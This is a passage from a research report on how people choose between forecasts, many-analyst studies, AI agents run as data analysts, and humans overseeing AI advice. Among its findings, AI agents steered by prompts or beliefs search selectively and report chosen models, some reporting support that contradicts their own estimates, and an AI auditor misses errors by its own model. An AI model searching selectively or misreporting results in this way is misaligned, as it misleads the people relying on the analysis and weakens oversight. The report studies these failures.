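Individuals in that experiment did no better on scaled error than a plain average of all four models, and did worse on percentage error. De Baets and Harvey (2020), in *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, got a more favourable result. They asked 191 people to select the model that seemed to perform best, and these choices beat an average of the models' forecasts, possibly because participants could see a visual record of the models' past performance. Participants chose better when the models differed more in quality and when the series contained less noise. Choosing the worse of two similar models does little harm to the forecast, so the effect of noise is more worrying for a company with erratic sales.

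In their second experiment, 161 people made a forecast, saw a model's forecast, and could then revise their own. Better models influenced them more, and they relied more on good models as they gained experience. People can evidently learn which model to trust if they see enough results.

Petropoulos and colleagues thought that people look at a forecast and reject it if it seems an unlikely continuation of the past. In *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, Petropoulos and Siemsen (2022) turned this idea into a formula that compares a model's forecasts for future months with the data from past months and favours forecasts that resemble the past. It can therefore evaluate forecasts before the actual sales figures exist. They tested it on more than 100,000 series and report that choosing models this way can improve accuracy. This partly weakens the case for human choice, since it suggests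 that software can do some of what people do by eye.

Their mathematics also shows how the AIC can miss a real pattern. Suppose that the company sells *γ* more chairs in every second period, and that sales also vary randomly with a standard deviation of *σ*. After *n* periods, a version of the AIC corrected for short series can be expected to prefer the seasonal model to a flat one only if

ln(1 + *γ*²/4*σ*²) > 2(*n* − 1) / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)).

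The left side measures how much better the seasonal model fits, and it shrinks as the noise grows. The right side comes from the penalty for the extra parameter, and it shrinks as the history gets longer. If the true difference is ten chairs and the company has 20 periods of data, the corrected AIC will tend to choose the flat model once *σ* exceeds about 14 chairs. With 80 periods, that threshold rises to about 31 chairs.

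In simulated series with a seasonal pattern, Petropoulos and Siemsen found that their formula chose the right model more often than the corrected AIC or cross-validation did, especially when the series were short. For trends, its advantage in short series almost disappeared in longer ones. They expect smaller differences in real data, where patterns change.

The formula did worse than the corrected AIC when the simulated series had no trend or season. For those series, both the formula and cross-validation too often chose a complicated model that treated noise as a pattern. People are prone to the same mistake. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a tendency to see patterns in randomness, and a case study in which some managers couldn't tolerate models that left noise unexplained. Whether someone choosing by eye does better than the AIC therefore depends partly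 on how often the series she looks at contain real patterns. A planner who knows that people buy garden chairs in spring has good reason to expect a seasonal pattern even in noisy data, while someone looking at an unlabelled graph doesn't.

An analyst who has chosen a model may still have to set its parameters. *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models* (Petropoulos and Spiliotis, 2025) tested how well people do this for the simplest form of exponential smoothing, which has one parameter between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the forecast reacts to the latest month. If the forecast was 1,000 chairs and the company sells 700, a parameter of 0.2 lowers the next forecast to 940, and one of 0.8 lowers it to 760. The study found that human choice could improve accuracy here too, but that people anchored, staying too close to an initial value. The number that the software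 displays first could therefore influence the forecast.

### Choosing between a model and oneself

The chair company's manager may also have to choose between a model and human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues studied this choice in their 2015 paper on algorithm aversion. In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how successful MBA students had been, as a percentile among their classmates, from details in the students' applications. One group first practised on 15 students and saw how far off their own predictions were. A second group saw how far off a statistical model was, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

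People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People who had seen their own errors didn't lose as much confidence in themselves.

The effect also appeared when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some earlier studies of this kind, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although in the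 smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

People who saw only the model's errors had nothing to compare them with, so their loss of confidence isn't obviously unreasonable. Participants were right to think the model was poor at predicting MBA success, since its average error was about 22 percentiles, but their own was 27. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, predicting the 50th for everybody would give an average error of about 25, so most participants would have done better by ignoring the applications and doing that. Showing a baseline like this next to both sets of results might have made the model look better and their own judgement worse. Little money was at stake, since choosing their own predictions over the model's cost people an average of 40 cents.

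In another study, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it, but they seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because it draws on separate experiments. If it holds, a company might do better to have someone other than the planner who makes the forecasts decide whether a model should replace them.

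Logg, Minson and Moore found an apparently opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. People were more likely to follow identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, since people may well start out trusting an algorithm and then judge its errors harshly. In the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves (3.75 versus 2.92 in the larger airline study). *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a study of how honestly people behave towards human and machine auditors, also says that these attitudes depend on context and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

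*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with West Point cadets and again found more rejection than acceptance. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rate of rejecting correct advice was 45% among the public and 44% among the cadets. The study labels every such rejection algorithm aversion. That definition is much looser than the one used in this report, because it includes people who preferred their own answer without ever having seen the algorithm err.

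The way an algorithm is described can also change people's willingness to use it. In five studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used algorithms more for financial or healthcare tasks when the algorithms were labelled as "learning". A manager who keeps a model because its supplier says it is learning would still need to check whether its errors are getting smaller.

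### Letting people change the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its predictions, even slightly. Some control over the method seems to have a similar effect. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* cites laboratory experiments from 2002 in which people accepted software forecasts more readily if they could select the model themselves.

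In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment with a new task. The 280 participants used facts such as the temperature and the time of day to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. They knew that the model's average error was about 80 bicycles. One group could either use the model's predictions unchanged or do without the model, and 51% chose the model. A second group had the same choice but could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, and 74% chose the model. A third group always saw the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked.

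Average errors were 128 bicycles in the first group, 110 in the second and 100 in the third. The first group's average implies that people who refused the model had an average error of nearly 180. If those who refused it in the second group were equally inaccurate, those who used it and could adjust it had an average error of about 85. On this rough calculation, small adjustments slightly worsened the model's predictions, and the second group did better than the first because more people used the model. In the third group, people did not have to commit to the model and could change its predictions as much as they liked, and they added about 20 bicycles to its error.

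Letting people make limited adjustments to a model's forecast may therefore be worthwhile even if most adjustments make the forecast less accurate, provided that people would otherwise refuse to use the model. This benefit doesn't exist in a company where staff already have to use the forecast. Deciding whether to allow adjustments also requires knowing how accurate people are without the model. Bohlen and colleagues knew this because they had the true number of rentals for every hour, but the chair company would need to collect its planner's unaided forecasts and wait for the sales figures.

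Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of the participants graphs of how the model used each fact. This made little difference to whether people chose the model (64% with the graphs, 60% without). People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, but this could have been chance. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect that small reliably.

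Of the 280 participants, 68 had a smaller average error than the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people who see a model's predictions can find and correct some of its mistakes. But each participant made only 20 predictions, so some of the 68 were probably lucky.

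## Studies in which many analysts work on the same data

In the experiments on choosing a forecasting model, the researchers picked the candidate methods and knew the right answers. An analyst at work usually has to come up with the methods and can't check the result against a known answer. For example, the chair company's manager might ask whether last spring's discount increased sales. One analyst might compare that spring with the previous one, another might compare shops that offered the discount with shops that didn't, and a third might measure sales by revenue instead of by the number of chairs sold. Nobody can score their answers, because nobody knows how many chairs the company would have sold without the discount.

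Researchers can measure how much an answer depends on the analyst by giving the same data and question to many independent teams and letting each team choose its own method. Since every team has the same sample, chance differences between samples can't explain why their answers differ.

### Football, brain scans and financial markets

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in this direction, and the other nine found no significant effect. The 29 analyses used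 21 different combinations of covariates, the other facts a model takes into account, such as a player's position.

In a brain-imaging study that Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020, 70 teams received scans of 108 people who were making decisions about gambles. Each team answered nine yes/no questions about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Figures in the commentary *The Failure of Blobology* show that 84% of teams answered yes to one question, about 6% to each of three others, and between just over 20% and 37% to each of the remaining five. On the question that divided the teams most, two teams picked at random would give opposite answers almost half the time.

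The commentary attributes the disagreement to the teams' choices in processing the scans and partly to the yes/no format. Two teams with similar results can give opposite answers if one result falls just above the cutoff for significance and the other just below. But the format can't fully explain the disagreement, because the teams' maps of active areas also overlapped very little.

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, ran a larger study in finance. They gave 164 teams 720 million trade records from European share-index futures and asked for the yearly change in six features of the market. For market efficiency, the extent to which prices move unpredictably, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. Menkveld and colleagues call this span the nonstandard error, by analogy with the standard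 error, which measures uncertainty from sampling. The typical team's standard error would correspond to a span of 3.4 points, so the choice of method added at least as much uncertainty as sampling did.

Some of the spread clearly came from the time scales that teams chose. Teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find that efficiency had declined, while some that compared days and months found that it had increased. The source is often harder to find. Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and tried to catalogue every decision each team made. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports that the catalogued decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results.

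### Whether expertise or review narrowed the spread

Expertise explained little of the variation in analysts' results in the football and immigration studies. In the finance study, teams with better publication records and more senior members produced fewer extreme estimates, but the middle half of their estimates covered no narrower a range. Experience may matter more elsewhere. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, many researchers analysed recordings from another brain-imaging technique, and their experience was one of the factors associated with how reproducible the results were.

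The evidence is also mixed on whether peer review ratings predict how much results vary. Silberzahn and colleagues had the analysts rate each other's work, and the ratings didn't explain the variation in results. In the finance study, outside reviewers scored each paper, and an increase of one standard deviation in that score was associated with a nonstandard error (the spread of estimates across teams) about a third smaller. Estimates also varied less among papers whose code reproduced their results more faithfully.

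The finance teams could then revise their work in stages. They first received comments from two reviewers, then saw the five top-rated papers, and finally could report any estimate they liked without supplying code. Over the whole process the nonstandard error fell by 47%, though no single stage had a statistically significant effect. Some teams may have corrected mistakes, while others may have moved towards the papers that reviewers liked, which the last stage explicitly allowed. Either would reduce the nonstandard error, but only corrected mistakes would be a reason to trust the new estimates more.

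### The same task for many AI agents

AI agents that write and run their own analysis code have made these studies much cheaper. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the finance design with 150 agents and ten years of trading data for an American index fund. The agents also disagreed, and the underlying model strongly influenced their methods. Of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model, 87% measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next. All of those running on Anthropic's Opus model used variance ratios, which compare the size of price movements over shorter and longer periods. Fifty runs of one model might therefore look like a consensus when they only reflect that model's tendency to use a particular method.

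Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change their measure for at least one question, but left the spread almost unchanged. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80–99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. On the question about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. It's hard to see an analytical reason for the two groups to switch in opposite directions.

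Prompts can also change the conclusions of AI analysts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses using four models, three datasets and five prompts. The most sceptical prompt described the hypothesis as probably false, and the most extreme one told the agent to maximise the evidence for it by any means. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the extreme prompt than with the sceptical one. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, without further instruction, made only a modest difference.

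Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, including the one about immigration and the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents' conclusions still differed systematically depending on which belief they had been given. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues scrambled the immigration data to remove any real effect.

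The two studies may differ because each of Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 models over ten rounds and then report one. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between their results grew as they saw results and decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a model to report. An analyst's belief may do little harm in a single analysis but more when the analyst can keep trying models.

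*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results varied between runs even when the model, prompt and other settings were the same. However, it tested only one task on one dataset and did not let the models revise their code.

### Whether reviewers could tell good analyses from bad

Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and it passed 67% of the runs. It rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to seek confirmation, compared with just over a fifth of the others, so it detected some of the aggressive searching. But the analyses it passed still tended to favour the result the prompt had asked for. The auditor also missed some of the rare cases in which an agent reported support for a hypothesis although its estimate pointed the other way. It ran on a version of Sonnet that also produced some of the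 analyses, and it rejected that model's analyses least often, perhaps because they were better or because the auditor tended to miss the same problems as the model that wrote them.

Miao and colleagues had AI and human reviewers judge each analysis from a summary of its method, about as detailed as in a published paper. The AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 analyses. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of them, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority of the three passed 78% of the 40. Miao and colleagues conclude that most of the analyses were sound and that the real danger is selective reporting.

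The reviewers' agreement was too weak to give the first part of that conclusion much support. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). If it passed 86% of these 40 as well, two reviewers passing analyses at random, at rates of 86% and 78%, would also agree about 70% of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). Agreement among the human reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most analyses passed, but the reviewers often disagreed about which ones should fail. There was also no ground truth about which analyses were unsound, so the pass rates can't show how many unsound ones the reviewers missed.

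Selective reporting is also difficult to catch, because a summary of the chosen model might look respectable while leaving out the 99 models that the agent tried and discarded.

### From disagreement to unreliable judgement

A wide spread of answers suggests that analysts' judgement is unreliable if they are all estimating the same quantity. If two teams' estimates of that quantity differ by ten percentage points, at least one team must be wrong by five points or more.

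Analysts who disagree often aren't estimating the same quantity. Gao and Xiao's agents found that trading volume had risen by 6.1% a year if they measured it in dollars, and fallen by 4.6% a year if they counted shares. Both can be true when share prices rise. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25. Specifying the measure of volume in the question would have removed nearly all of this disagreement.

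Many readers took the football study as a verdict on the social sciences. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed its data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and challenged that reading. Bertran and colleagues, who used the football data as one of their three datasets, specified in advance the exact quantity that the agents had to estimate, so that the results would not differ because agents were answering different questions. The agents' estimates still varied widely. When the agents were given the documented method of one of the original human teams, their estimates clustered around that team's result. An ambiguous question therefore explains some of the spread, but agents can also disagree about how to estimate a clearly specified quantity.

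Some choices are simply mistakes. Menkveld and colleagues describe one that arises when a team estimates a yearly trend by averaging the ratio of each day's value to the previous day's. If a measure alternates between 100 and 110, it has no trend, but its daily ratios alternate between 1.10 and about 0.91. These average about 1.0045, which compounds to growth of about 211% over a year of 250 trading days. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives the correct answer of zero. A competent reviewer could spot this mistake without knowing the true trend.

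The football data listed each player's league at the time the researchers obtained the data, not at the time of each red card. A team that adjusted for league, a seemingly careful choice, would therefore have used the wrong league for some cards.

Some disagreement is likely to remain even when analysts make no mistakes and answer the same question. In Miao and colleagues' analyses of immigration and welfare, comparing countries with one another tended to give positive effects, while comparing each country with its own past tended to give negative ones. Both approaches are defensible, and the data don't show which is better. Such disagreement means that each analyst should be less confident than the standard error suggests, though it doesn't show that either was careless. Most of the finance teams underestimated how much their results would differ.

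Agreement between analysts is weak evidence that an analysis is right. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated the yearly change by fitting a straight trend line, and none used the relative changes that 58% of the human finance teams had used. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged this. If the trend line were unsuitable, every agent would have made the same error, and the spread of their estimates would not reveal it.

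### Running every defensible analysis

A specification curve shows the results of many defensible analyses instead of one. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs all the combinations, and plots the estimates in order of size. With two measures of sales, three comparison groups and two ways to adjust for the weather, the chair company's analyst would have 12 estimates of the discount's effect. If all 12 are positive, the manager needn't worry much about which one is best. If the sign depends on the comparison group, he knows to ask about that choice. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this approach to researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

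Gao and Xiao had AI agents build such sets of analyses for ten published papers, producing 1,755 estimates. For one paper, 95% of the estimates had the same sign as the published result, but only 3% were also statistically significant under the test the agents considered appropriate. A single reanalysis would probably not have shown that the sign was much more robust than the statistical significance.

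The result depends on which analyses are included. An option that nobody thought of has no influence, while ten minor variants of one method count ten times. Miao and colleagues report that 71% of their 4,392 immigration analyses gave a negative estimate, but this doesn't mean there is a 71% probability that the effect is negative. Adding indefensible options can also make a solid finding look fragile. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a warning by Del Giudice and Gangestad that a set of analyses assembled without justification can become an analytic "black hole".

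Screening the options takes the kind of judgement that the curve was meant to make less important. Of the 1,857 options that Gao and Xiao's agents listed, a separate agent rated 281 invalid and 624 questionable. In three of the ten papers, it rated the option behind the paper's own headline result as invalid. The original researchers might well disagree. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied a similar process to many more papers, with one run and one AI auditor for each. It acknowledges that different agents might have produced different lists and ratings.

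Miao and colleagues go a step further and use the distribution to judge individual results. Their *m*-value for a reported estimate is

*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses at or below it, share at or above it).

If 2% of the analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.04. On the immigration question, 13.5% of the human researchers' analyses had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from choosing at random among the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents used, so some of the unusual results may come from ideas the agents didn't have.

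### Choosing the method in advance

Researchers who preregister a study record their method publicly before they see the results. This prevents the kind of search that Miao and colleagues observed, in which agents used earlier results to decide what to try next and then reported a model that suited their beliefs.

Preregistration does less to reduce honest disagreement between analysts. Everyone who completed the finance study was guaranteed co-authorship, so the teams had no reason to hunt for significant results, yet their estimates still varied widely. If all 164 teams had preregistered their methods, they would probably have registered different ones and disagreed about as much. A preregistered plan shows that the researchers didn't choose the method for its result, but another reasonable plan might have given a different answer.

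Researchers can also get data that their analysis plan didn't anticipate. Menkveld and colleagues preregistered how they would analyse the teams' estimates. One team then reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year, which pulled the average of all the estimates up to 446%. The researchers switched to statistics that extreme values can't distort, kept the original version of the paper available, and explained how the results differed. The change was sensible, but the plan couldn't be used to justify it, so readers had to judge for themselves whether it corrected a problem or merely suited the researchers.

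## Experiments on noticing that a model is wrong

Experiments on noticing errors have known right answers, unlike the studies of many analysts. The researchers also know where the model goes wrong, because they recorded its errors beforehand or introduced them. They can therefore measure whether people catch a single wrong output, the planner's problem in March, and whether people notice that a model has got worse, her manager's problem after a bad half-year.

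### A diagnostic system that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 people an AI system that deteriorated as they used it. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using the system's advice and pictures of each sound. The paper calls the participants physicians, but only 11 were experienced doctors, while 19 were doctors still in training and 18 were final-year medical students.

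The researchers told everyone that the system had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests. They edited its advice by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Each block of ten contained five normal and five abnormal sounds. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with pictures of a different sound, as a further sign that something was seriously wrong.

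Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first of four blocks and 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system would have done alone. In the other three they did better than the system, so they must have rejected some of its bad advice, but they were less accurate than the unaided answers that half of the participants had to give before seeing the advice for each sound. The accuracy of those unaided answers didn't fall significantly over the four blocks.

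Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes. The higher figure may include some people who said so only because the question suggested it.

Participants apparently never found out whether they or the system had been right. Schlicker and colleagues describe a procedure in which people classified a sound, rated their confidence, sometimes rated their trust in the system, and went on to the next sound. The experiment therefore resembles a clinic where the true diagnosis arrives much later, and it gives little evidence about people who learn the correct answers as they go.

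The lack of feedback matters most in the last block, where the system was always wrong. Because the task was yes/no, a participant who realised this could have reversed every answer and classified all ten sounds correctly, just as if the system had always been right. The advice was least useful in the third block, where the system was right half the time. Three of the six sounds it called abnormal were abnormal, but so were two of the four it called normal, so its answers contained no information.

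Participants had some evidence of the failure. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time on her own. If the system had still been 96% accurate and their errors were independent, she would have disagreed with it on about two sounds in ten. In the last block, she would have disagreed on about eight in ten. A system with its advertised accuracy would produce that many disagreements in only about one block in 5,000.

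But like the supervisor described earlier, participants couldn't tell from disagreements alone who was at fault, and they seem to have partly blamed themselves. Those who judged first lost confidence in their unaided answers, although these were no less accurate, and they did so before they lost trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement rather than the system's.

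### Judging before seeing the answer

Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the machine's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, techniques that make people think about a case before they can accept a machine's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people reject bad advice, but it didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the people who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice straight away.

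The gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying individual scores, the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The mismatched pictures may also have affected the two groups differently. Still, judging first gave discouragingly little protection. These participants had already committed to an answer, but after seeing the advice they changed enough right answers to wrong ones to finish below their own unaided accuracy.

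Some people resisted the advice much better than others. In the first block, individual scores varied about as much as chance alone would produce with ten yes/no questions. In the last block, their standard deviation was 25 percentage points, compared with about 16 from chance alone. Taking account of work experience or self-rated skill didn't change the main results, so a hospital couldn't easily use either to choose its overseers.

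*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested how people responded to a sudden drop in the quality of advice. Before the drop, about 70% of participants' final moves were advantageous. This fell to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the following five as participants partly adapted. The drop had no detectable effect on how often their unaided first answers were correct, so the bad advice caused the decline. In the main analysis, only 8% of participants returned to at least 90% of their own earlier level within those ten trials.

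### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Even a system that hasn't deteriorated sometimes gives wrong advice, and people may accept it because of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

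When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45.5%.

These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice because it is measured against correct advice rather than no advice. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists with some cases they would have misjudged alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong advice left people worse off than no advice in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals.

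People can also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true. The participants saw scores from a lie detector that the researchers had invented. One group knew that its detector was right 89% of the time.

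The researchers measured performance by the chance that a true statement gets a higher truthfulness score than a lie, so guessing would score 0.5. The accurate detector scored 0.90, but the people who could see its judgements scored only 0.76, so they would have done better by copying it. A second group had a detector that was right only 54% of the time, and they did about as badly as the detector.

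Participants moved furthest from the detector's judgement when it was most confident that someone was lying. This is partly because of the scale, since someone who ignores the detector ends up furthest from its most extreme scores. But participants moved much further from confident judgements that a statement was a lie than from equally confident judgements that it was true, and the scale can't explain that difference. Loconte and colleagues suggest that it arises because people assume honesty by default, dislike accusing others, and overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

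Both groups misjudged how good they were compared with the machine. The people judging heart sounds, who had a misleading accuracy figure, trusted themselves too little, while the people judging statements, who had a correct one, trusted themselves too much.

### Help that makes people repeat the model's errors

People are most useful as a check on a model when they make different mistakes from the model's, and advice can make their mistakes more similar. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. They used the most common answer among three raters for each question.

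Without help, the raters answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and the AI model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which to believe would have reached 78%. In another condition, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short argument for it.

| Raters' accuracy | No help | Three suggested answers |
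|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions that Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

The overall score barely changed, but the share of all questions on which the raters could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The raters improved on questions that Sonnet already got right, which is of little use to anyone who has Sonnet's answers. The pattern was similar with another form of help, in which the model Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of them.

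Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate online study and can't establish that participants were assigned to conditions at random, so they don't treat these differences as effects of the help. The Sonnet answers in the table also came from separate runs, not from the advice given to raters. On two of the eight question sets, Sonnet could search the web in those runs but not when advising raters, so its advice may sometimes have been wrong where the scored answer was right.

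The problem shows more directly in questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. Among raters who picked an answer from the list, only 11% picked the right one in a set of questions about lying, and 16% in a set about emotional conversations. Choosing from the list at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. They may have found the wrong answers plausible for the same reasons that Sonnet did, or its arguments may have persuaded them.

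The results also varied by subject. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while the three suggested answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. An organisation that tested such help on only one kind of question could easily misjudge its effect on others.

Automatic routing between people and models, which brought no average gain in the results described earlier, also failed to undo the damage from the suggested answers. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, a system that chose between Sonnet and a rater by their confidence was 7.2 points less accurate if the rater had seen the suggestions. The benefit of the suggestions on questions that Sonnet got right largely disappeared, because the system already chose Sonnet's answer most of the time. A company that wants its planner to catch a model's errors may therefore do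 better to ask for the planner's forecast before showing her the model's, and to keep both forecasts.

### What the average experiment found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well they performed together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

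The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The combination of person and algorithm scored 0.64 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the researchers pick the better one after seeing the results, and luck may have put it ahead. It is also less relevant to a court or hospital that must keep a person in charge, where an improvement on people alone may be enough.

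Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. In more than 95% of the combinations of people and AI, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average therefore mostly describes how well people do when they decide whether to take an AI's advice.

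*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. This might mean that newer systems or designs worked better, but an average from fewer studies is less certain.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 review, they found that a typical study had one session, 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included feedback.

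With feedback, people and AI together scored on average 0.12 above the better of the two alone, but without it they scored 0.17 below. The evidence for a difference is weak, since the 95% interval for the gap just includes zero. The evidence was stronger among studies in which the AI explained its answers, where the combination scored 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether similar explanations tend to accompany right answers.

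None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. The paper reports that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 results from 420 papers. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Almost none of the studies had appeared in the earlier review, so newer AI doesn't seem to have removed the problem. The agents may have missed papers or misread numbers,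 and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Citations that reviewers could check

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a legal task. A default judgment is a court's ruling in favour of the party that sued when the other party never responds. Since nobody contests the claim, court staff have to check it, and in Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case.

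The researchers built an AI assistant that helps with seven legal requirements, such as proof of the debtor's address. For each part of a requirement, it works as follows.

1. It searches the case files for relevant pages and extracts quotes and tables.
2. It looks for each extract in the original documents and discards any that it can't find there.
3. It recommends whether to accept the requirement as satisfied and cites the remaining extracts. A reviewer can open the cited page and read the highlighted passage.

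Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were then randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but students without it judged more of those same items correctly, so the assisted students still relied on some bad advice.

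The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. When an AI is more accurate than people, people working with it usually do worse than the AI alone. But students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points. These gains were not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the usual loss.

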